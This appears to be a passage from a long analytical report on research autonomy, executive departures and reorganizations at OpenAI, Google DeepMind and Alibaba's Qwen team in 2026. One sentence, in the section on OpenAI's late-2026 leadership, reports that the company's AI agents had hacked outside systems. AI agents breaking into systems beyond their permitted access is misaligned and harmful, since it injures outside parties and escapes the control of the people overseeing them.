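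She also helped recruit researchers. In January 2026 she announced the return of Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described the episode as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent. Metz had moved to Meta by August.

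Simo attributed her exit to illness, so it is not evidence of who won arguments at OpenAI. She took medical leave in the spring of 2026 and told staff in July that she was stepping down because her chronic illness had worsened, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. She had been there less than a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, reported that she would become a part-time adviser.

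OpenAI's other prominent outside hires were mostly commercial. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a marketing chief, a head of partner programs, a researcher from Meta and the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw. The company was also about to hire Shazeer from Google. But it had promoted its own people to the most senior research posts. Pachocki, who had resigned on the night of Altman's dismissal and then returned, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and Mark Chen became chief research officer.

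### Did ChatGPT take computing power from research?

OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees who spoke to the Financial Times. Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that researchers there apply to top executives for computing "credits". In the months before February 2026, researchers who worked on something other than language models were often refused credits or received too few to test their ideas properly. People on the image and video teams also felt neglected.

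This is compatible with French-Owen's account of small groups starting projects without permission. A researcher can begin almost anything with a few chips and no approval, but needs credits to show that an idea works at a larger scale, which it must do before anyone will adopt it. One former senior employee told Criddle that OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that getting resources for it was so hard that "you always felt like a second-class citizen".

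Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He added that researchers were exploring questions beyond any single product in hundreds of projects they had started themselves.

Both accounts may be true, because the two sides may mean different things by long-term research. If Chen counts work on the next generation of language models as long-term, most of OpenAI's research computing could qualify even while a scientist with a different approach gets almost nothing. The employees complained about how the company divided its chips among kinds of research. To answer that complaint, OpenAI would have to publish each team's credits before and after December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

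The employees' version is more convincing on this narrower point because ten people is a large number for such a story, and they described a specific procedure and its results. But reporters hear more from people whose requests failed than from people whose requests succeeded, and some of the ten had already left the company.

Jerry Tworek's departure is the best documented individual case. Tworek, a vice president of research, had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On January 5, 2026, he announced that he was leaving after nearly seven years. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reported that he wanted to try research that was difficult to pursue at the company. He had in mind continual learning, a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it learned before.

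People close to Tworek told Criddle that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which led to a standoff with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing designs were more promising. WIRED also reported, in a headline carried by Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving, sources say*, that OpenAI had sided with Pachocki.

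Neither Microsoft nor Simo appears in these accounts of the dispute. One researcher who had risen inside OpenAI overruled another, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. Pachocki knew enough to judge the proposal, so he had less reason to defer to Tworek than an outside executive would have had. The dispute is also clearer evidence of lost autonomy than LeCun's exit from Meta, since Tworek reportedly asked for specific resources and did not get them. Pachocki may still have been right, because a lab cannot fund every promising idea.

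After Tworek left OpenAI, The Decoder reported his view that fixed organizational structures make research across teams difficult, and that high pay makes researchers afraid to risk their jobs on uncertain ideas. Under such conditions, people may give up ambitious projects before anyone rejects them. OpenAI's size could explain part of this. It had about thirty employees when Tworek joined in 2019, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), and roughly 4,500 in July 2026, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*.

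Investors may also have influenced these choices without asking for anything. OpenAI needed enough revenue to justify a valuation of $500 billion, and ChatGPT had 800 million users. But Google and Anthropic had released strong models, so OpenAI would probably have concentrated on language models even if donors had supplied all its money.

### Who led OpenAI in late 2026

Altman remained chief executive, and Pachocki and Chen continued to lead research. On September 6, Pachocki signed *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on keeping AI under control, as chief scientist. On September 30, Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review interview in which Chen, as research chief, defended the company's safety record after its AI agents had hacked outside systems. Chen said OpenAI had paused training of its latest model.

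OpenAI put Brockman, a founder, in charge of products rather than another outsider. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* reports that he officially took over product strategy in May after filling in for Simo, and put Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, in charge of the core product group. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reports that Brockman kept the ChatGPT business when Simo stepped down. By August, The Verge called him the company's day-to-day operational leader, though Palazzolo's chart, updated only weeks earlier, still described him as spending most of his time writing code.

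Brockman used his new authority over other executives. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reported that in August he told Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack who had been chief revenue officer for eight months, that her time at OpenAI was ending. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Dali Rajic, from the security company Wiz, replaced her. One Axios source called the executive departures a long-overdue removal of leaders who had performed poorly.

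Reporting lines changed more for safety researchers than for most of their colleagues. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations under a new vice president, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The merger could give safety researchers easier access to models and chips. It could also leave them competing for credits in an organization that mainly builds stronger models, without a separate safety chief to argue for them.

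## Google DeepMind and the end of its chief executive post

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, and Google did not appoint a successor. Google had owned the lab for twelve years. No new investor or outside leader was involved, so any freedom that researchers lost there needs another explanation.

### From London start-up to Google's main AI lab

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014, turning down a higher offer from Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). Cai put the price at around $650 million in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. The purchase gave Google formal authority over the lab, but Hassabis continued to run it from London.

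Demis Hassabis spent years seeking more independence for DeepMind, according to Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI*. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had asked for a separate legal structure for their sensitive research, and that Google had ended the talks. Without that structure, the lab's independence could last only as long as Google's executives chose not to interfere.

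Google interfered in 2023, after ChatGPT had caught it off guard. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an American research unit that Jeff Dean had co-founded in 2011. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab and Dean its chief scientist. ITPro's article *Demis Hassabis* noted that Hassabis would lead a larger team and have more say over Google's AI strategy.

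Pichai continued to expand the lab in 2024. In April, he told staff in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving the model-building teams of Google Research, a separate division, into Google DeepMind to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". In October, he added the team behind the Gemini app (Pichai, 2024, *The AI opportunity*).

Hassabis now controlled far more people and chips than DeepMind ever had on its own, but Google's products depended on his lab. The scientists who stayed in Google Research were still responsible for quantum computing, algorithms and applied science, but no longer helped build the largest models.

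The lab's researchers lost some freedom to publish while Hassabis was still in charge. The Financial Times reported the stricter review and the six-month embargo in April 2025, sixteen months before he stepped back. The rules tightened even though Hassabis had co-founded the lab and won a Nobel Prize in 2024, which suggests that having a respected scientist in charge does little to protect researchers' freedom to publish. Pichai and Hassabis did not announce any change to the rules in August 2026.

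### Kavukcuoglu's authority before August 2026

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis, had been at DeepMind for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games. LeCun, who taught him at New York University, calls him a great engineer who picked up rare skills in managing research, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026).

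In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, then the lab's chief technology officer, the additional title of chief AI architect of Google. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he would move from London to California and report to Pichai as chief AI architect and to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

Kavukcuoglu soon had more authority than his formal position gave him. For *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Five said Kavukcuoglu had overseen the models for more than a year by August 2026. Four said some other DeepMind leaders had lost influence over the same period. Two said Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after getting it started in 2023.

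Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, also had influence, though he held no executive title. One of Cai's sources said that Brin had steered resources toward particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. In April he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the lab had to move faster. Another source said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing, and by August the two men sat side by side in California, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*. Researchers could get chips through Brin if he liked their projects, but those in London were less likely to meet him.

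### The changes of August 5

Google announced the official changes in two memos from Pichai and Hassabis, published together in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet; still head of Isomorphic Labs |
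| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer under Hassabis; chief AI architect and senior vice president under Pichai | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind under Pichai; still chief AI architect |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google DeepMind | Left to co-found Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Senior engineers and researchers at Google | Left with Dean |

Kavukcuoglu's new job covered Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the app and developer teams. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on the lab's major decisions. Hassabis was to advise him and the other leaders. An Alphabet spokesperson said Hassabis would have few direct reports.

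Kavukcuoglu remained a senior vice president, a rank he had held for more than a year, but he took charge of the rest of the lab and had one manager instead of two. Most researchers now had one fewer executive between them and Pichai.

The next day Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a lab-wide meeting that everyday work would stay the same. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure, according to two of Cai's sources. The effect on researchers would depend on which teams moved, because they would notice a transfer of the people who recruit staff or clear papers for release far more than a transfer of event planners. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the lab's structure.

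### Dean's new company

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's for-profit arm. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), Dean said it would automate the cycle of scientific experiments, starting with machine learning research. Alphabet is a founding investor, and Google's cloud division supplies the computing power.

This is almost a license-and-hire deal in reverse, because Google invested in a company that its leaders were leaving to start. It gave up formal authority over four famous engineers and received shares in their new company. Pichai did not disclose the size of the stake or whether it carries voting rights. Google may have some influence even without votes, because it supplies the company's computing power.

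Dean gave a reason that directly concerns autonomy. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company can make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. His reason is about what Google's shareholders would accept and does not necessarily mean that anyone had rejected his ideas. He may also have had less to do. According to *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026), Dean had few direct reports and ran no major division.

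A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's move were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*), though reporters treated them as one event. Neither Google nor Dean has explained why both came on the same day.

### Did the lab lose independence?

Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and that the lab, without its own chief executive, was becoming part of the larger company. One of them called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

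Martin Peers argued in The Information that the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab from day to day. Albergotti's two sources, who knew Hassabis's thinking, agreed that the handover had been at least a year in the making, and said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. But the report that OODA Loop summarized, which drew on a dozen people, described executives growing frustrated with Hassabis. People close to Hassabis have reason to describe the loss of his title as his choice, though both accounts could be true, since he may have wanted to give up the post while his colleagues wanted him to leave it.

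Peers is probably right about the August 5 announcement, and the engineers are probably right about the years before it. If Kavukcuoglu already ran the models, the announcement took little real authority from anyone, because authority had already moved to California unannounced. The second of Fortune's engineers said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Comparing researchers' freedom in July and September 2026 would therefore miss most of the change. It would be better to start the comparison in early 2025, before Kavukcuoglu's promotion.

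Google's promise of "research autonomy" is difficult to test because the spokesperson did not say who would have it. If Kavukcuoglu makes the major decisions, the lab may well be autonomous in that its own head decides, but its researchers could still have less choice than they had under Hassabis. Replacing a chief executive with a senior vice president makes little difference to autonomy, because Pichai could overrule a DeepMind chief executive too. The change may have lowered the lab's standing inside Google, as some employees told Axios.

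Kavukcuoglu's background matters more because he has built this kind of system for over a decade, and Aghion and Tirole's model predicts closer scrutiny from a manager who can judge proposals himself. Hassabis could judge them too, but he was often elsewhere. One engineer told Fortune they had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini. Google answered that he was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. His absence probably gave Gemini researchers more autonomy, at least until Kavukcuoglu began to oversee their work.

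People who worked on other projects had the most to lose. Hassabis had pursued a wider range of projects than rival labs did. Three people told Reuters that he made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective, and insiders said he had opposed some efforts that could have earned Google money. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. One of Cai's sources said senior leaders of the cloud division welcomed Hassabis's successor and expected a more product-oriented Gemini.

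The cloud division and the lab also compete for Google's own AI chips, which are in short supply. Cloud leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease tension over dividing the chips. He might do that by finding a fairer procedure or by giving the cloud division a larger share, which would leave DeepMind's researchers with fewer chips even if no one cancelled a project. Google does not publish how it divides the chips, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

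The most specific evidence of lost autonomy concerns the staff of the leaders who left. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of those leaders had rare freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. Their freedom had depended on a few powerful managers who protected it. FAIR's junior researchers were in a similar position when Meta laid off their directors.

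Part of the case for giving researchers less freedom comes from people who knew Gemini well. Two of Cai's sources said that disagreements among the project's many leaders, along with a shortage of chips, had left too little computing power for coding, which turned out to be critical. The writer M.G. Siegler, quoted in The Week's *Google*, thought there had been "too many cooks in the kitchen". One person with the final say can settle such arguments quickly, but if that person decides wrongly, nobody else has the chips to try the alternative.

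### Why people left in 2026

Google lost several prominent researchers before the reorganization. John Jumper announced in June that he would join Anthropic, and Shazeer left for OpenAI the same week. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Two other AlphaFold veterans, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. The three current DeepMind employees and one former employee who spoke to Nolan described several causes for the departures but did not say which applied to whom.

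Late models were one source of frustration. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, then missed that date and another in mid-July. Engineers blamed the delay on the company's failure to prioritize coding the previous summer, when it was concentrating on search and on competing with ChatGPT. The frustration was partly about autonomy, since the engineers who thought coding mattered could not redirect the project. But people also like to work on the best model, and some would have left a team that was behind however much freedom they had.

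Money is the simplest explanation for the departures. Rivals made aggressive offers, and employees described colleagues moving to labs that had not yet gone public, hoping their shares would make them rich. Google responded with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff. Only labs preparing a stock market listing could attract people with one, so a sudden run of exits in the summer of 2026 would be unsurprising even if nothing had changed inside DeepMind.

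Burnout had more to do with pace. One engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that such constant pressure usually fails. Nolan's sources talked about exhaustion and having to catch up for the second time in four years. They did not complain that long hours on a late product left them no time for their own ideas, though this can reduce autonomy in practice.

Alex Turner gave a different reason for leaving. He resigned in June, after more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, over Google's April contract with the Pentagon. The contract lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Turner wrote that he had argued against the deal internally for months and tried to win Dean's support, without success.

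Turner's exit is the clearest of these cases because he named the decision he objected to, but it is weak evidence about research autonomy as defined here. His account concerned who may use the lab's models and did not mention being stopped from choosing a problem, getting chips or publishing. The staff never had a formal say over customers, only Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, which the company removed in February 2025. Hassabis was chief executive when Google removed the pledge and when it signed the Pentagon contract.

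All of these people left before the August reorganization, so it did not cause their departures. But rumors of a shift to California had circulated for months, and Nolan's sources mentioned a "background pressure" of work moving there. A London researcher who expected to lose influence might have accepted a rival's offer a little sooner.

Former employees may also be unable to speak freely. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over military contracts, made public an employment agreement that forbids researchers to disparage DeepMind for life. It also reports that the company was looking to amend the clause in existing contracts. While such a clause applies, a DeepMind researcher's polite farewell is very weak evidence of how free they felt.

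### What Gemini 4 says about the new structure

Google's models improved greatly in the months after the change. In August its best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on the Artificial Analysis index. On October 28 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), though only selected users had access to the model. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third overall when it was released on November 18. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that, as a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task.

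Work on Gemini 4 began before the reorganization, so the model can't be credited entirely to that change. Hassabis mentioned the model's progress in the memo announcing his new role, and Google had already said that training was under way. Decisions about its design and data therefore date at least partly from when Hassabis was chief executive and Dean and Vinyals were still helping to lead Gemini. Coding, the older models' weakest area, was also already a "big focus" inside the lab.

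Kavukcuoglu also remained in charge of the models. He had already overseen them for more than a year, so his new title doesn't explain Gemini 4 or the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, though he may deserve credit for the first and an equal share of blame for the second.

Faster releases are a more plausible effect of ending the post. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and four of Cai's sources had blamed the company's bureaucracy for slow releases. With one fewer executive to consult and a single person entitled to decide, Google could have approved trained models for release more quickly. Several models could also have been ready at about the same time. Internal records of how long each model waited for approval would help distinguish between these explanations.

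### The union bid

While executives were taking authority away from London, some of the London staff sought a formal say. On May 5, 2026, they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. The request covered about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Nolan called the request the first formal attempt to unionize at a frontier lab. Its main purpose was to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI, according to a union statement in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

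Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily on May 20 but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, 2026, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the unions would represent. In November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

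On December 1 Steinhorn, whose account is sympathetic to the organizers, reported that the London staff would soon vote on union representation. The group had by then grown to about 1,200 people. The organizers want a right to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons, such as technology that would let armies automate killing. That would be an unusual decision right for a researcher. It would allow researchers to turn down an assignment, which the engineers whom Meta drafted in April could not do, but it would not let them choose a project or claim chips for it.

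A vote for the union might not win staff the right to refuse projects. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind's legal position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies people work on. If that is correct, Google would have to grant the right voluntarily. The employees think it might, because their skills are scarce and the company worries about losing more of them. OpenAI's staff forced out most of a board in 2023 by threatening to resign, but Microsoft had promised them jobs and they agreed on what they wanted, whereas many at DeepMind barely noticed the Pentagon contract.

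## Alibaba's Qwen team: a senior hire without an outside investor

Lin Junyang resigned from Alibaba on March 3, 2026, about two months after the company hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind. Lin was the technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, and some observers concluded that Alibaba had put Zhou in charge of Lin's team. Alibaba owned Qwen throughout and no outside investor had bought into it, so a deal like Meta's with Scale cannot explain Lin's resignation.

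Alibaba hired Zhou Hao to run one stage of training, and Lin kept the same manager, so the reporting does not support the idea that Zhou replaced Lin. A plan to break up Lin's team threatened his authority more than the hire did.

### What Lin ran

The Qwen team was part of Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's AI research arm, under Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Lin joined Alibaba in 2019, straight from a master's degree at Peking University, and became Qwen's technical lead at the end of 2022.

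The fullest account in English is Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* (2026), which draws on reports by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Lin's team did its own pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and its own post-training, which improves how the model reasons and follows instructions. It also worked on images and code. In mid-2025 it began building its own infrastructure team. Until then it had relied mostly on a cloud platform that served the whole lab. Lin argued that all these groups should work closely together.

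Lin seems to have had a great deal of strategic autonomy. When a proposed merger with Wan, the lab's image and video team, failed, Qwen built its own image model. It also moved into speech and robotics, although other teams in the lab were already working on both. A member of Tongyi Lab told reporters that before 2023 Qwen had developed with little attention from the rest of the company and few interruptions. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of delegation.

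Lin had much less control over resources. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*, a translation of 36Kr's report, describes a core team of just over 100 people. ByteDance's equivalent division, Seed, reportedly had close to 2,000. In March, employees asked executives why start-ups could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own researchers didn't have enough. Zhou Jingren blamed "historical" factors and said a broader plan was coming.

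### The planned split and Zhou Hao's job

In early 2026 Tongyi Lab planned to divide Qwen by function, separating pre-training, post-training, visual understanding and image generation, and to merge the parts with other teams in the lab. Lin would have managed less than before, though it is unclear from the reports which part he would have kept.

| | Before 2026 | Plan in early 2026 | Late 2026 |
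|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Qwen | Lin Junyang | Lin, with a smaller team | Liu Dayiheng |
| Executive in charge | Zhou Jingren | Zhou Jingren | Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive |
| Head of post-training | Yu Bowen | Zhou Hao, under Zhou Jingren | Zhou Hao |
| Training stages | Together in Lin's team | Separate teams across Tongyi Lab | No published chart |

Zhou Hao had spent about four years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on Gemini, and three at Meta. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that he would replace Yu, not Lin, as head of Qwen's post-training research. 36Kr reported on March 4 that his formal role and reporting line were still under discussion. *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026) cited LatePost as saying that Liu was acting head of post-training after Lin left, so Zhou may have started later than the first reports implied.

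None of these accounts describes Lin as reporting to Zhou Hao. A person close to the team told Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, that both men reported directly to Zhou Jingren. A different version spread early. On March 4, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* that a researcher from Google's Gemini team appeared to have been "put in charge of Qwen", though he said he had not confirmed this.

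Even with Zhou Hao as a peer, Lin could have lost a lot of authority. Yu had run post-training within Lin's team. If Yu's successor answered to Zhou Jingren, Lin would lose control of a stage that largely determines how a finished model behaves. Lin stood to lose much of his team even though his manager stayed the same. LeCun, by contrast, got a new manager at Meta but said that nobody told him what to work on.

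### Why Lin resigned

Lin announced his exit on X just after midnight on March 4, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." That afternoon he told colleagues to keep working as planned. In a March 7 farewell, which DoNews' *林俊旸* summarized, he said this was all he could do for Qwen and encouraged his successors. He did not mention Zhou Hao or the reorganization in any of these messages.

A Qwen contributor, Chen Cheng, replied to Lin that "leaving wasn't your choice," according to Vonng. This is the most direct statement from a colleague, and it sounds as if Alibaba had dismissed him. But 36Kr confirmed that Lin had submitted his own resignation, and LatePost reported that it surprised the company. Chen did not explain her remark, but she may have meant that the reorganization left him no job he could accept.

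At an emergency staff meeting on March 4, Alibaba's executives said they were expanding Qwen, not shrinking it, and that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. Jiang Fang, who ran human resources, admitted that they had communicated badly. She also said that bringing in new people "will inevitably change the formation of the team." That was the closest management came to connecting the hire with the reorganization, and she did not connect the hire with Lin's resignation.

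That last connection is an inference from timing and unnamed sources. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) reported that Zhou Hao's arrival caused tension and that Lin did not accept the new arrangement easily, but added that nobody had confirmed a single reason.

The planned split explains more than the hire does. It would have taken both post-training and image work away from Lin, and nobody reported that Zhou Hao would run image work. So Lin would have lost much of his authority even if Alibaba had promoted someone internally to head post-training. The split also went against what he had argued for a year about how to build models. Still, the split and the hire are hard to separate completely, because the new post-training team needed a leader and Zhou Jingren had recruited one.

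Lu's source instead blamed Alibaba's habit of assigning several teams to the same important project. Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi, a well-known AI scholar who joined Alibaba in February 2025 and moved to Tongyi Lab that September. Hoi's results were reportedly disappointing, while Lin's team delivered Qwen 3.5. If this is right, Lin had already worked alongside one senior recruit for months without resigning, so the arrival of another is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, this account comes from one unnamed person, and Hoi had not taken over part of Lin's team.

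Alibaba also wanted more commercial return from its models. LatePost reported that some executives called Qwen 3.5 a "half-finished product." Lu cited market data that put Alibaba Cloud's share of China's AI cloud market at 27% in the first half of 2025, against 49.2% for ByteDance's cloud service. The Qwen app grew from about 31 million monthly users in January 2026 to 203 million in February. Recode China AI suggested that serving them would leave fewer chips for research. These conditions would have put pressure on Lin even if Alibaba had not hired anyone from Google.

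He also had other options when he resigned. Investors and large companies had already approached him, and in August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai company that works on AI agents, as The Next Web's *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* reported. Its first investors, including Tencent, valued it at about $2 billion.

### How many people followed him

Yu left the same day as Lin. Kaixin Li, who had worked on several Qwen models, also posted a farewell, and 36Kr reported that several younger researchers resigned.

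Some accounts make the departures after Lin's look more numerous than the evidence supports. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen's coding models, had already left in January and joined Meta, but *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) listed him among those who announced their departures after Lin, quoting his post "bye qwen, me too." *阿里还需要周靖人吗？* (DoNews, 2026), a commentary published in June, claimed that the team had lost nearly half its strength overnight. That would be around 50 people in a core team of just over 100, but the reports name only a handful.

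One departing researcher wrote that "Qwen is nothing without its people," borrowing a line OpenAI's staff had used when they fought for Altman's return in 2023. Liu, then the head of reinforcement learning, put the team's questions to the executives at the March 4 meeting. The executives did not bring Lin back, and the head of human resources said that the company would not put anyone on a pedestal or keep a person at any cost. Lin, unlike Altman, had resigned, and the accounts of that week at Alibaba don't mention a job offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff.

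### Who took over

Alibaba confirmed Lin's departure on March 5. It also set up a task force of Eddie Wu, Zhou Jingren and the group's chief technology officer, Wu Zeming, to direct resources from across the company to its models, according to *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (Pan and Chen, 2026). Zhou ran Qwen temporarily.

On June 8 Alibaba merged Zhou Jingren's model division with another lab to create Token Foundry, a division that Eddie Wu runs directly. Zhou Jingren, who had recruited Zhou Hao and whose lab had planned to split Qwen, thus lost direct control of the models about three months after Lin left. He became Alibaba's chief scientist, with the job of setting up an institute for long-term research. DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) argued that each of his three new titles that spring was grander than the last and carried less power over the business.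 Alibaba denied rumors that he had resigned.

In September Alibaba made Liu the head of Qwen's language models. Two employees said this made the leadership clearer after several reorganizations, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu had joined Alibaba in 2021 and helped develop every generation from Qwen 1 to Qwen 3.5. Alibaba thus gave Lin's old role to a colleague who had questioned management in front of the staff, rather than to the recruit from Google. Zhou Hao also stayed. On November 27 the Qwen team denied a report that its post-training chief had left and threatened to sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

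It is unclear how much of the planned split Alibaba carried out. After March, Liu ran pre-training and was also acting head of post-training and coding, so one person led the stages that the plan would have separated. Alibaba may have abandoned that part of the plan, or it may have been short of experienced leaders.

### Model releases and open weights

An investor told 36Kr in March that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the whole group left. By September the team had released Qwen3.8 and was training Qwen4, according to DoNews' *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Its strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks but seventh on its general index. The team clearly kept making progress, though nobody can say how far Qwen would have got under Lin.

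Lin had been the public face of Alibaba's policy of releasing model weights for anyone to download, and Recode China AI predicted that the company would now invest less in it. Eddie Wu promised staff on March 5 to keep the policy, and Liu repeated the promise in September. The number of releases suggests that Alibaba kept the promise. It published more than 400 open models between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 11 a month. The total passed 460 by late September, an increase of about 9 a month since March. The totals are rounded, so the difference between the two rates means little.

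A count of models does not show whether Alibaba still releases its best ones openly. It already kept some flagship models closed while Lin was in charge, so a closed flagship after March is not evidence that his exit changed the policy. More useful signs would be longer delays before open releases, or a model size that Alibaba used to release openly and no longer does. Two of Alibaba's choices do not look like a retreat from open releases. It put out Qwen3.8-Flash, which uses its next model design, ahead of Qwen4, and it gave priority to an open 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen4.

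### Wu Yonghui at ByteDance and Yao Shunyu at Tencent

Two of Alibaba's rivals gave recruits from US labs more authority than Zhou Hao received. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google, in early 2025 to lead basic research at Seed. Zhu Wenjia, who had been running Seed, stayed, and at first both men reported to ByteDance's chief executive. With close to 2,000 people, Seed would lose some senior researchers in any year, so a later departure is evidence against Wu only if something ties it to his decisions.

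Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of its language models and AI infrastructure. It initially kept the established leaders but changed their jobs. Wang Di, a deputy head of the language model department, stayed on under Yao. Jiang Jie, a vice president who had overseen Tencent's models, kept responsibility for data teams.

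How ByteDance and Tencent divided the work also makes it harder to blame outside recruits for the split at Qwen. According to Geopolitechs, ByteDance organizes its main models by training stage, much as Tongyi Lab planned to do. Tencent, by contrast, gave Yao both model training and infrastructure, the combination Lin had been building at Alibaba.

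## Labs that took large investments under founder control

Alibaba could plan to break up Lin Junyang's team because it owned Qwen outright. Founders who raise outside money can guard against such interference with founder control, meaning share or board rules that let them outvote investors. The founders of Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI kept investors from taking charge by different means. AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's new company, has published little about its investors' rights. Founder control protects founders in disputes with investors, but it rarely helps researchers who want more chips or a different project, because those disputes are usually with the founder.

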